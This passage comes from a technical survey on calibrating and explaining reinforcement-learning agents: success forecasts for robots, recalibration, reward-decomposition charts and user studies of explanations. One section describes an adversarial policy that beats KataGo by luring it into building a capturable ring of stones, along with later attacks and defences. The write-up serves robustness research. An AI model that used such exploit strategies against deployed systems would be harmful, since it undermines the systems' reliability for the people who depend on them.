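In the six-room task, Cruz and colleagues' robots explored with *softmax* selection, which favors actions with higher Q-values but still tries the others. If moves were reliable, a robot that had learned the route and stopped exploring would reach the table every time, but the learning-based estimates leveled off near 90%. Continued exploration could explain the gap, as could slow learning in some of the 20 agents. Running the trained robots with exploration turned off would help separate the two explanations.

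### The best of several noisy estimates

Even when the policy is the right one, estimation errors don't always average out. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Let two actions each have a true 50% chance of success, and let each estimate be 10 points too high or too low with equal probability. At least one of them is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages

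$$0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 55\%$$

With four such actions, the average is almost 59%. Each update then passes the excess back to earlier states, and without discounting, the excess does not shrink.

SARSA's target doesn't take a maximum, but a displayed chance can still be too high for the same reason. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate is too high, so the chosen action looks better than it should beside the rejected ones. One remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and read its value from a second set, learned from separate data. In the example above, the second set would average the correct 50%. Taking the lower of two estimates, as soft actor-critic does, also reduces overestimation, but it can make the displayed chance too low.

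### What agreement in six rooms can show

Cruz and colleagues support their methods that use fewer resources mainly by showing that the estimates correlate with the memory-based counts. But Pearson's correlation ignores level and scale. If one method always gave half the percentage of another, such as 45% when the other gave 90%, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

The noisy control correlated much less well, but it was about right on average because its random errors largely cancelled out. A smooth estimate that was always 30 points too low would have correlated better, because a constant error does not affect correlation.

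The mean squared errors do measure how high or low the estimated probabilities are, but only relative to the memory-based counts. With only six rooms, the exact chance of success can be calculated for every room, action and policy, and those values would have been a much better baseline.

### Over 99% sure and about to lose

In Go, a program's value estimate is a success probability, because each game ends in a win or a loss. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned largely by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. The attacking program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, but the attacking program loses to human amateurs.

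KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the capture. Forecasts of 99% in games with a 2.7% win rate have a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The researchers also found that KataGo predicted results with much smaller errors in games against itself than in the games it lost to the adversary. A calibration test on ordinary games could therefore have missed the weakness, because such games rarely contain the positions that arose in those losses.

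One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo's developers then began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original adversary won almost no games after that. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the updated program at 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a later attack that won 56% of games against a newer version examining 65,536 positions per move.

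These opponents searched for KataGo's mistakes, so a 99% estimate isn't usually this misleading. But a delivery robot can also meet conditions that weren't in its training, and its owner can't tell from a high percentage that this has happened.

### Measured calibration in robots

Robot researchers have recently begun to compare stated chances of success with outcomes on a larger scale. Much of this work concerns *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so they have no Q-values to convert, but many assign a probability to each possible movement.

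The probability a model assigns to an action is a poor substitute for that action's chance of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot arm moving with an empty gripper. If the human demonstrators opened and closed the gripper at random, the model assigns about 50% to each action, although neither affects the task.

Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities each model assigned to its chosen movements and compared the averages with outcomes. They used 22 combinations of model and simulated task suite, with 500 runs each. Only some combinations were fairly well calibrated before the first move. In several that they tracked through the task, calibration improved until about halfway and then leveled off or got worse. Late in a failed run, a model can assign a high probability to its next movement even though the task can no longer succeed.

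Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead trained a separate predictor on the outcomes of completed robot runs. They proved that when the only reward is 1 for success, the policy's value function is the forecast with the lowest possible Brier score at every moment of a run. This supports the idea behind Cruz and colleagues' learning-based method. The two methods also learn in a similar way, moving each forecast toward the next one and only the last toward the actual outcome. The robot predictor has the advantage of learning about a policy that no longer changes.

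Their data include 30 successful and 30 failed attempts by a physical robot arm at each of 13 tasks, so a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The table gives the predictors' Brier scores on tasks they had trained on and on new ones.

| Forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Average movement probability | 0.290 | 0.294 |
| SAFE, an earlier predictor that uses the model's internal activity | 0.220 | 0.288 |
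| SAFE with the new training method | 0.150 | 0.215 |
| New method, using movement probabilities only | 0.204 | 0.228 |

The new method helps, but its score of 0.215 is only modestly better than a coin flip's. The earlier predictor looked useful on familiar tasks but did worse than a coin flip on new ones.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage and converts the result into a probability. In simulation, this method was compared with a constant forecast equal to the average success rate. The constant forecast had a lower calibration error (0.017 against 0.062) but couldn't tell failures from successes. VLAConf ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 88% of the time and had a better Brier score (0.068 against 0.094).

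Its results on a physical arm were less convincing. The last column gives the score of a constant forecast equal to each task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that their signal stays informative on physical runs, but a constant forecast equal to each task's success rate did slightly better on all three tasks. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows the exact rate in advance. Still, an owner who had kept a tally of successes and failures for each task would probably have forecast about as well.

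### Recalibration

Developers can correct a biased forecast without retraining the robot. *Platt scaling* fits a curve to past forecasts $c$ and their outcomes:

$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c + \beta)}}$$

The two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, stretch and shift the forecasts. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve for each part of a movement, such as wrist rotation or gripper position. In some cases, this cut calibration error by almost 20% compared with using one curve for all parts. Averaging the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction reduced the error by up to about 40%.

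A correction's reliability depends on the runs used to fit it. Huang and colleagues' method scored well in tests with changed lighting, objects and layouts, but they had first refitted the curve to labeled runs from each changed test suite. Their results therefore show how well recalibration can work after someone has collected outcomes under the new conditions, but not how well the old curve works when a robot first meets them.

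Recalibration also can't restore information that the original number lacks. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops such corrections for value estimates and separates the error they can remove from the error that would remain under any function of the original estimate. This limit matters for the logarithmic formula because a Q-value of 0.12 can mean either certain success after 20 steps of discounting or a 12% chance of success on the next move. No correction that uses only the Q-value can give the right probability in both cases.

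Another approach is to change the robot's policy. *CalVLA* (2026) trains a model on the outcomes of its attempts so that its movement probabilities are higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. Because the policy changes, developers also have to check that the robot still performs its tasks as well as before.

### Alarms with a guarantee

Sometimes an operator only needs a warning of when to step in. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold for such a warning from past runs. A developer could record the highest risk score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of triggering the warning, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its thresholds from successful runs in a similar way.

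This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't give a chance of success. In 1,000 runs with 900 successes, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 45 false alarms. If the alarm also catches 60 of the 100 failures, 57% of the flagged runs are real failures. If it catches only 10, the figure is 18%, even though the guarantee is the same.

It also assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the old ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the runs must be independent samples from a single distribution. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons this assumption fails for real robots, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate them.

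An imperfect risk score can still be useful for deciding when to help an agent. In 300 simulated runs, Huang and colleagues briefly handed control to an expert policy in the 10% of runs with the highest risk scores. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, while helping in a random 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%. But they picked the runs after seeing each complete unassisted attempt, so a live system might not do as well.

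### Exact probabilities from a model

When developers have a complete model of the task, they can calculate the chance of success instead of estimating it. A *probabilistic model checker* uses the probability of every possible transition to calculate the chance of reaching a given state.

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied this to an agent that orders blood platelets, which expire within five days. Under the trained policy, the chance of running out of stock within 100 days (200 model steps) was 2.9%. The full model has about 1.68 million states, but the calculation needed only the 5,209 that were relevant to the question and that the policy could reach.

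The checker can also provide details that a single percentage leaves out. For example, in about half of the stockouts, stock dropped from five or more units straight to zero, so a low-stock warning triggered below five units would have come too late.

For the best possible policy, the chance of running out was about 3 in 10 billion. The gap between this and 2.9% shows how much a success probability depends on the policy it assumes. This affects the tests in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026), which used exact probabilities to grade language models' answers about seven small tasks. The strongest of three models passed 85% of the tests and the smallest passed 43%, below the 51% for random answers. The tests assumed optimal play from each state, so a language model could pass them and still misstate the chances of the user's actual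 agent. The same checker could grade answers about a particular agent by computing the probabilities under that agent's policy.

These probabilities are exact for the model, but the model may differ from the world. Gross's model uses demand figures from one regional blood bank in the Netherlands and leaves out any day with demand above 20 units. Omitting those days probably makes little difference to the 2.9%, but a figure like 3 in 10 billion depends on extremely rare runs of high demand, some of which the model excludes.

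## Are the displayed values what decides the action?

A forecast can be exactly right without affecting the agent's choice. For example, the blood-platelet agent orders the same stock whether or not anyone runs a model checker on it. To judge whether a displayed value is faithful, a user has to know how the agent picks its actions, and this varies widely among the agents that the field's methods cover.

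| How the agent picks an action | What the display usually shows | Effect of deleting the displayed values |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the action with the highest sum of component values | The numbers in that sum | The agent can't choose |
| An actor network outputs the action | Values from the critic that trained the actor | None, once training is over |
| It uses its own Q-values, and a separate predictor runs beside it | The predictor's forecasts | None |
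| It searches ahead before acting | Often the estimates from before the search | Depends on how the search uses them |

### When the sum decides

An agent trained with drQ takes the action with the highest total value, so the reward difference explanation (RDX) is calculated from the same values that determine its choice. The hospital robot's total was 0.3 for the lobby and −2.7 for the service corridor. If a developer adds 4 to the corridor's punctuality value while the program is running, the robot will take the corridor.

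Saulières writes that knowing the type of reward an agent seeks is sufficient to understand its choice. For this kind of agent, that fairly describes why one action outranked another. It doesn't cover exploratory moves, which the agent makes at random regardless of the displayed values.

Lin and colleagues, whose agent computes its Q-values from predicted outcomes, call an explanation *sound* if the weighted differences in those outcomes add up to the difference in Q-values:

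$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_i W_i\,\big[x_i(s,a) - x_i(s,b)\big]$$

The equation alone is a weak test of whether the displayed values decide the action. If one route has 2 more units of predicted sunshine and a Q-value 3 points higher, a weight of 1.5 satisfies the equation even if the robot has no light sensor. Lin and colleagues' explanations pass a stronger test because their agent can calculate Q-values only from the displayed predictions.

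### When an actor decides

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that developers discard the critic once the actor has been trained. If they keep it to draw bar charts, the charts show the estimates of the critic, which helped train the actor but does not choose its actions.

The actor may not have learned what the critic was teaching. Training nudges the actor's output uphill on the critic's values, and it can stop at a local peak. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, measure the shortfall by comparing the actor's action $\mu(s)$ with the best one available:

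$$\text{gap}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu(s))$$

Suppose a robot is approaching a pillar and its actor steers left.

| Component | Left (chosen) | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Collisions | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **−3** |

Every angle between the left and right peaks leads into the pillar, so small adjustments can't move the actor from the left peak to the right one. The right peak is higher by 3, so the RDX favors it over the action the robot took. An interface could at least flag any chosen action whose RDX differences add up to less than zero.

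Jain and colleagues used TD3, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, to train an actor on a simulated pendulum with some ranges of action ruled out. The actor ended at a peak in its final critic's values that was not the highest one. Soft actor-critic, which spreads its choices over a range of actions, can also get stuck. *AFU* (2024) shows this in a toy problem, where fixing the center of that range at a better action gave a much lower loss than the actor had reached by itself.

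As a remedy, Jain and colleagues train several actors, have each propose an action, and execute the proposal with the highest Q-value. With a decomposed critic, the sum of its component Q-values would decide among the proposals, so an RDX between any two of them would be exact again. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) removes the actor by using a Q-function whose maximum is easy to find.

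### When the numbers come from beside the agent

Cruz and colleagues' robot learns a table of success probabilities but doesn't use it to choose actions. Belief maps and the event forecasts of Ruggeri and colleagues don't influence the agent's choices either. Lin and colleagues object that the consequences van der Waa and colleagues simulate also have no influence on what the agent chooses.

These forecasts can still be what a user needs when the question is what will happen rather than why the agent chose an action. For example, a passenger may want to know whether the taxi will run out of fuel.

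### When the agent searches first

Suppose a robot's network assigns a value of 5 to going left and 4 to going right. Before moving, the robot simulates a few steps each way, finds a locked door on the left and lowers that value to 2, so it goes right. A chart of the network's original values would show the robot choosing the lower-valued action.

The chart should use the values from after the search. If the robot simulates $k$ moves and then relies on its network, each component's value is

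$$Q_c^{\text{search}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_{c,t} + \gamma^k V_c(s_k)\right]$$

where $V_c(s_k)$ is the network's estimate for component $c$ in the state where the simulation stops. The parts add up to the searched total if every component follows the same simulated moves. Even then, some search programs play the move they examined most often, which isn't always the one with the highest value.

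Ruggeri and colleagues argue against explaining actions with runs simulated in a learned model, because small errors build up over many steps and a few runs cover only some of the possible futures. That is a good objection if the user wants an accurate forecast. But if the agent used those runs to choose its action, a mistaken run is part of the reason it acted and belongs in the explanation.

### A decomposed critic in practice

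MacGlashan and colleagues worked out how to use reward decomposition in agents with an actor. Their recipe applies to any actor-critic algorithm that learns Q-values. The critic gets one output per reward component, each output learns with the algorithm's usual update, and the weighted outputs are added back together to train the actor. In SAC-D, the actor minimizes

$$L_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \pi(u \mid s) - \min_{j\in\{1,2\}} \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{(j)}(s,u)\right]$$

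Here $u$ is an action sampled from the actor, $j$ indexes the two critic networks, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the algorithm rewards varied behavior. The agent's expected future bonus for varied behavior is a separate component, so a chart with only the designer's components leaves out part of the total.

The researchers tested SAC-D on eight simulated tasks: Lunar Lander with continuous engine power, a two-legged walker with and without obstacles, and five other bodies, including a humanoid. Each task's reward was already a sum of two to nine terms, so they only had to expose those terms. With an adjustment for conflicts between components during training, SAC-D scored slightly better overall than ordinary soft actor-critic, but its results varied more and it trained far more slowly.

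Their main tool for explanation is *influence*, which measures how much a component affects the agent's action. Ideally, one would remove the component, find the new best policy and see how far the action moves:

$$\mathcal{I}_i^*(s) = \lVert \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{\neg i}(s) \rVert$$

The symbol $\neg i$ means "without component $i$". Retraining for every component would be far too slow, so MacGlashan and colleagues keep the current values and compare a single training step with and without the component:

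$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \rVert$$

where $a$ is the actor's action and $\lambda$ is the step size. Since $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by $w_i Q_i$, this simplifies to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \rVert$$

A component's influence is therefore how steeply its value changes around the chosen action. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 2 meters per second, with a progress value of $10v$, a battery value of $-5v^2$ and a bonus of 50 for finishing its shift. The total is highest at 1 meter per second, where the slopes are +10 for progress, −10 for battery and 0 for the bonus. Progress and battery each have half the influence, and the bonus has none, even though its value is the largest on the chart.

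That even split is no accident. At a peak inside the allowed range, the slopes of all the components cancel, so no component can have more than half of the total influence. A larger share means that the action isn't at such a peak, perhaps because the actor is pressing against the limit of its range or hasn't finished learning. (The shares have to include the variety bonus for this to hold.)

The measure is also local. A penalty for hitting a pillar can have almost no slope at the angle the robot chose, even though that penalty is why the robot isn't driving straight ahead.

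On one run of the obstacle course, forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points, when the walker was about to fall into a pit and when it met an obstacle it couldn't pass. After meeting the obstacle, it stood still, apparently because standing was better than falling. In Lunar Lander, averaged over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. Juozapaitis and colleagues had noticed the same dominance in their bar charts.

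Influence also pointed to a fault in training. A beginner on the obstacle course nearly always falls, so the falling penalty dominated early on, the predicted value of forward progress stayed near zero, and many walkers learned to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight near zero and raised it to 1 during training. Over the first 200,000 training steps, the walkers made significantly more forward progress than with a constant weight. Because the researchers acted on the diagnosis and the behavior changed as expected, this is some of the best evidence that decomposed values reveal something real about an agent. However, it is evidence about what was holding back learning and doesn't explain why a trained walker took a particular step.

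Decomposed values also revealed the lander's above-zero crash values and the missing input behind its landing bonus. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that component values are less closely linked to actions in algorithms that train the actor on the rewards it collected instead of on Q-values.

### What the sum leaves unexplained

Even when the sum decides the action, an RDX doesn't show how the network computed the −6 for blocking people's way. Yau and colleagues state in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that they don't try to understand the internal computations that lead an agent to a particular Q-value. The same limit applies to every method here that takes its values from a network's output.

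*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a well-known failure of agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers later moved it, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level as before.

Suppose that agent had learned a separate "coin" value. In training, the coin was always in front of a wall, so the value would have been correct whichever of the two the network was responding to. Even if the displayed value had been accurate and had decided every move, a user would have been wrong to conclude that the agent was looking for coins.

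### Testing the bars

Some tests check whether the displayed values are accurate. In small worlds, researchers can calculate exact values, as Juozapaitis and colleagues did in Cliffworld. In larger ones, they can compare each prediction with the component's discounted reward over the rest of the run, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with their lander. To check the value of a rejected action, researchers have to force the agent to take it, often many times. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 runs still has a standard error of 1 point, which is twice the size of the collision bar in the hospital robot's RDX.

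These tests measure accuracy. An inaccurate value can still be faithful to how the agent chose, as with the phantom gold in Cliffworld, and an accurate value can play no part in the choice, as with Ruggeri and colleagues' traffic forecasts.

A test of faithfulness has to change something and see whether the choice changes too. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. The natural equivalent for component values is to change a component's weight. If all the other weights stay at 1, the bars predict that the preference will flip when the weight of component $k$ passes

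$$w_k^* = -\frac{\sum_{c \neq k}\Delta_c}{\Delta_k}$$

For the hospital robot, the differences other than the penalty for blocking people's way add up to 8.5, so the robot should switch to the service corridor once the weight on that penalty exceeds 8.5 / 5.5 = 1.55 times its original value. It should also switch if punctuality's weight falls below 0.4. The collision penalty would change the route only if its weight rose to more than seven times its original value. Adding these thresholds to the chart would be useful because they show how close the decision was.

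If an agent picks the action with the highest sum and the new weight applies only to this one decision, its choice must change at a weight of 1.55, so the test can only catch programming errors. An actor's choice won't change until someone trains it further.

Retraining is a different test, because the agent may find a new way to act. Suppose the robot could also cross the lobby slowly, keeping to the wall. This would lower its punctuality value from 12 to 6 and its blocking penalty from 6 to 1.

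| Route | Total, original weights | Total, blocking penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across the lobby | 0.3 | −5.7 |
| Service corridor | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Along the lobby wall | −0.7 | −1.7 |

If the penalty is doubled and the old policy stays fixed, entering the lobby still means going straight across it, so the robot takes the corridor, as the bars predict. After retraining, the robot enters the lobby again but keeps to the wall. The bars were accurate, but only for the old policy, so a hospital manager would be wrong to conclude from them that doubling the penalty will keep the robot out of the lobby.

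MacGlashan and colleagues give two formulas for influence that differ in the same way. The ideal one compares retrained policies, while the practical one keeps the current values. They don't report how well the two agree, although they could check this on a task as small as Cliffworld.

Published fidelity scores tend to measure how closely an explanation matches the agent, which is a looser test than whether the displayed values decide the action. *xSRL* (2024) explains an agent with a graph and scores how well the graph matches the agent's actions, its choice of policy, and its values for task and risk. For a soft actor-critic agent, the action score was 63.4%, and it fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent. Even a score of 100% would show only that the graph agreed with the agent's behavior, because a graph can match the agent's action and still give the wrong reason for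 it.

These studies omit several tests that would bear directly on faithfulness. Neither Juozapaitis and colleagues nor MacGlashan and colleagues retrained agents with altered weights to see whether individual choices flipped where the bars implied they would. MacGlashan and colleagues also don't report how often the actor's action had a higher total than the alternatives, which they could have computed with the critic they already had.

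### When an outcome is the agent's reason

Suppose the sum does decide the action, and the lobby route brings punctuality, a battery saving and less wheel wear. Some of these benefits may not be reasons for taking it. Under Ward and colleagues' causal definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

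In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

Sometimes losing a single outcome wouldn't change the decision. Someone may donate to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax, and would still donate if one of these benefits were missing, but not if any two were. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to count together, provided that losing a smaller set within it wouldn't change the decision. The definition also depends on the particular circumstances, so on a day when the robot would have been on time by either route, it didn't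 intentionally cause its punctual arrival by choosing the lobby.

Component values make the definition easy to apply if each outcome affects only its own reward. A set of outcomes $Y$ passes when

$$\sum_{c \in Y} \Delta_c \;\ge\; Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

and no smaller set within $Y$ does. The lobby's total is 0.3, so the question is which guarantees would raise the corridor to at least that.

| What the corridor is guaranteed to match | Corridor's new total | Intended? |
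|---|---|---|
| The lobby's punctuality | 2.3 | Yes |
| The lobby's battery use | 0.3 | Yes, but only just |
| The lobby's wheel wear | −1.7 | No |
| The lobby's blocking of people | −8.2 | No |

Less wheel wear was a benefit of the lobby but not a reason for choosing it, and blocking people was a side effect.

The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) also listed punctuality and battery use, but it doesn't always agree with Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. If the differences were +5, +4, +1 and −2, the MSX would list only the +5, since that outweighs the disadvantage of 2. Guaranteeing the +5 for the other action would still leave it 3 points behind, so the definition of intention requires the +4 as well. The MSX lists enough advantages to justify the choice, while the definition of intention identifies the advantages the other action would also need for the agent to lose its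 preference. Ward and colleagues' definition seems closer to what people mean by an agent's reasons.

This calculation uses the robot's own predictions, which is appropriate because intentions depend on what an agent expects. But the answer is only as faithful as the values behind it. If an actor chooses the actions, or a separate predictor supplies the values, the calculation gives the intentions of an agent that chooses by those values, which the real agent may not do.

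Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version that needs no access to the agent's values. An observer guarantees the outcome by changing the world, then checks whether the agent adapts. When researchers put the coin in front of the CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places did adapt, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such change and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so.

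Real agents rarely meet that condition, and checking every combination of outcomes is impractical. Five reward components have 31 possible combinations, which are easy to check with a table of values but require 31 experiments with a physical robot.

Testing even one outcome can give an unclear answer. The hospital could install a faster lift that made the service corridor as quick as the lobby. If the robot kept using the lobby, punctuality might not have been its reason, or its values might still be based on the old lift. Retraining it with the new lift would rule out the second possibility, but the result would then apply to the retrained robot, not the original.

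## Do these explanations help people understand agents?

A chart can show exactly the values that decided an action and still mean little to the person reading it. Finding out whether these explanations help requires testing them on people, which researchers have done in a handful of studies. The studies measured different things, from how well people could predict an agent's behavior to how much they liked the explanations.

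### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, which reported the strategy-game agent's "paranoia", mainly tested whether reward bars help people who know little about AI. Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 of the participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

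All participants watched the same agent play and stopped at the same 14 decisions. At each one, they predicted what the agent would attack and gave a reason before seeing its move. A control group saw only the move and its effect on the score, while the other three groups also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. At the end, participants wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these with a rubric that gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximizing its score.

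People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, wrote better descriptions than people who didn't (p = .0123). The group that saw both displays also did better than the control group (p = .005). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below .05 as significant. Saliency maps had a weaker effect that wasn't significant (p = .0858). People who saw only reward bars didn't do significantly better than the control group, so the evidence for reward bars comes from pooling the two groups that saw them.

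The paper's statistics also show how large the effects were. For a comparison of two sets of people, the share of the variation in scores that goes with the explanation is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{F}{F + d}$$

where $F$ is the reported test statistic and $d$ is the number of participants minus two. For reward bars, this gives 6.454 / (6.454 + 122), or 5%. For both displays against none, it gives 12%. These are real but modest effects, and most of the variation came from other differences between people.

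The instructions may account for some of the benefit. The tutorial described reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which is close to one of the four ideas in the rubric. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars.

Better descriptions didn't lead to better predictions. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation, and participants showed no sign of learning over the 14 decisions. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. At others, no group did better than random guessing among the four quadrants. At one of these, most participants expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, but it attacked an enemy elsewhere. Of the 19 people who predicted this correctly, 13 had seen reward bars. Nine or ten would be expected if the bars made no difference, so this is only weak evidence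 that they helped.

At three decisions, the group with both displays had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. One participant with both displays tried to weigh the agent's health, whether each target was a friend, and the enemies' health. A member of the control group picked the enemy with the lowest health, which was correct. Together, the bars and maps also added more time than they had separately, and people who saw both accounted for 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time.

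The control group's success also shows a weakness in prediction as a measure of understanding, because people can use a simple rule to predict correctly without knowing why the agent acted. The test was also demanding. Participants predicted each decision before they saw its explanation, so the bars could help only if people applied what they had learned from earlier maps to a new one.

### Working out an agent's priorities

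Septon and colleagues let participants see the explanation while they answered questions. They ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and analyzed answers from 127 people about simulated highway driving and 159 about Ms. Pac-Man. The highway study used four cars with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping right. The Ms. Pac-Man study used three agents that gave different weights to normal pills, power pills and ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

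Some participants saw scenes that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm had picked as important, and others saw scenes drawn at random from the agent's play. Within each group, half of the conditions included reward bars.

Reward bars improved accuracy in both studies. The p-values were between .014 and .018 for the highway and below .001 for Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS scenes helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, when there were no bars (p = .002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, but Septon and colleagues point to two cases where the agent's priorities were close together:

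| What participants saw | Correct about the car that preferred speed to lane changes | Correct that an agent preferred ghosts to normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars | 55% | 31% |

They conclude that the combination can help in such cases, but the evidence is weak. For the car, the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap (41% to 69% with HIGHLIGHTS and 34% to 54% without). For the ghosts, even the best group did no better than random guessing among the three possible answers.

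The main result is more reliable, but as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task suited reward bars unusually well. Participants had to say which reward mattered more to an agent, and the chart showed a bar for each reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had determined the correct answers from the agents' play and from their Q-values, which the bars also showed. A participant who always chose the taller bar would often have been right. The study therefore shows that ordinary people can read these charts after a short introduction, which is useful but falls short of showing that they understand the agent.

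Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, set a harder task. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw one moment of play with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. They also rated each kind from 1 to 5.

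| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Random guessing would give 25%. The expected rewards, which came from Temporal Reward Decomposition, ranked second for accuracy and last on every rating.

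Even that second place depends on a single goal. Participants recognized the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards and they could identify it by the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%, or (4 × 34.9 − 50.5) / 3. The charts probably contained more information than people could use. The survival agent earns half a point on every step, so its expected rewards should form a smooth row, while rewards for energy pills and ghosts should be much rarer. But people have to know the reward rules and think about them to spot the difference.

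Bars worked better than videos in one study but worse than a video in the other, probably because the bars gave different information. Septon and colleagues' bars had names like "eating normal pills", which nearly answered the question. The temporal bars showed when rewards would arrive but not what they were for.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With the temporal rewards, participants were confident or very confident in 180 of their 400 answers, and only 37% of those were right. With the sentence about the next action, they were very confident in 48 answers and got 21% of them right, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only for the video, from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones.

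### Engineers with a dashboard

Most of these methods were built for developers, who may get more out of a technical chart. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) tested a dashboard called XRL-DINE on 54 software engineers. The agent runs a web application. It can add or remove servers, or turn down a "dimmer" setting, which speeds up the site but lowers revenue. Its reward has separate parts for user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. The dashboard shows the value of each part for each action and flags decisions where the agent nearly chose a different action.

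Participants answered eight multiple-choice questions with the dashboard open. The researchers withheld the reward function so that nobody could look up which part had the largest weight. On average, participants got 76% right, compared with 21% for random answers, and took a little over a minute per question. A third of the participants answered all eight correctly.

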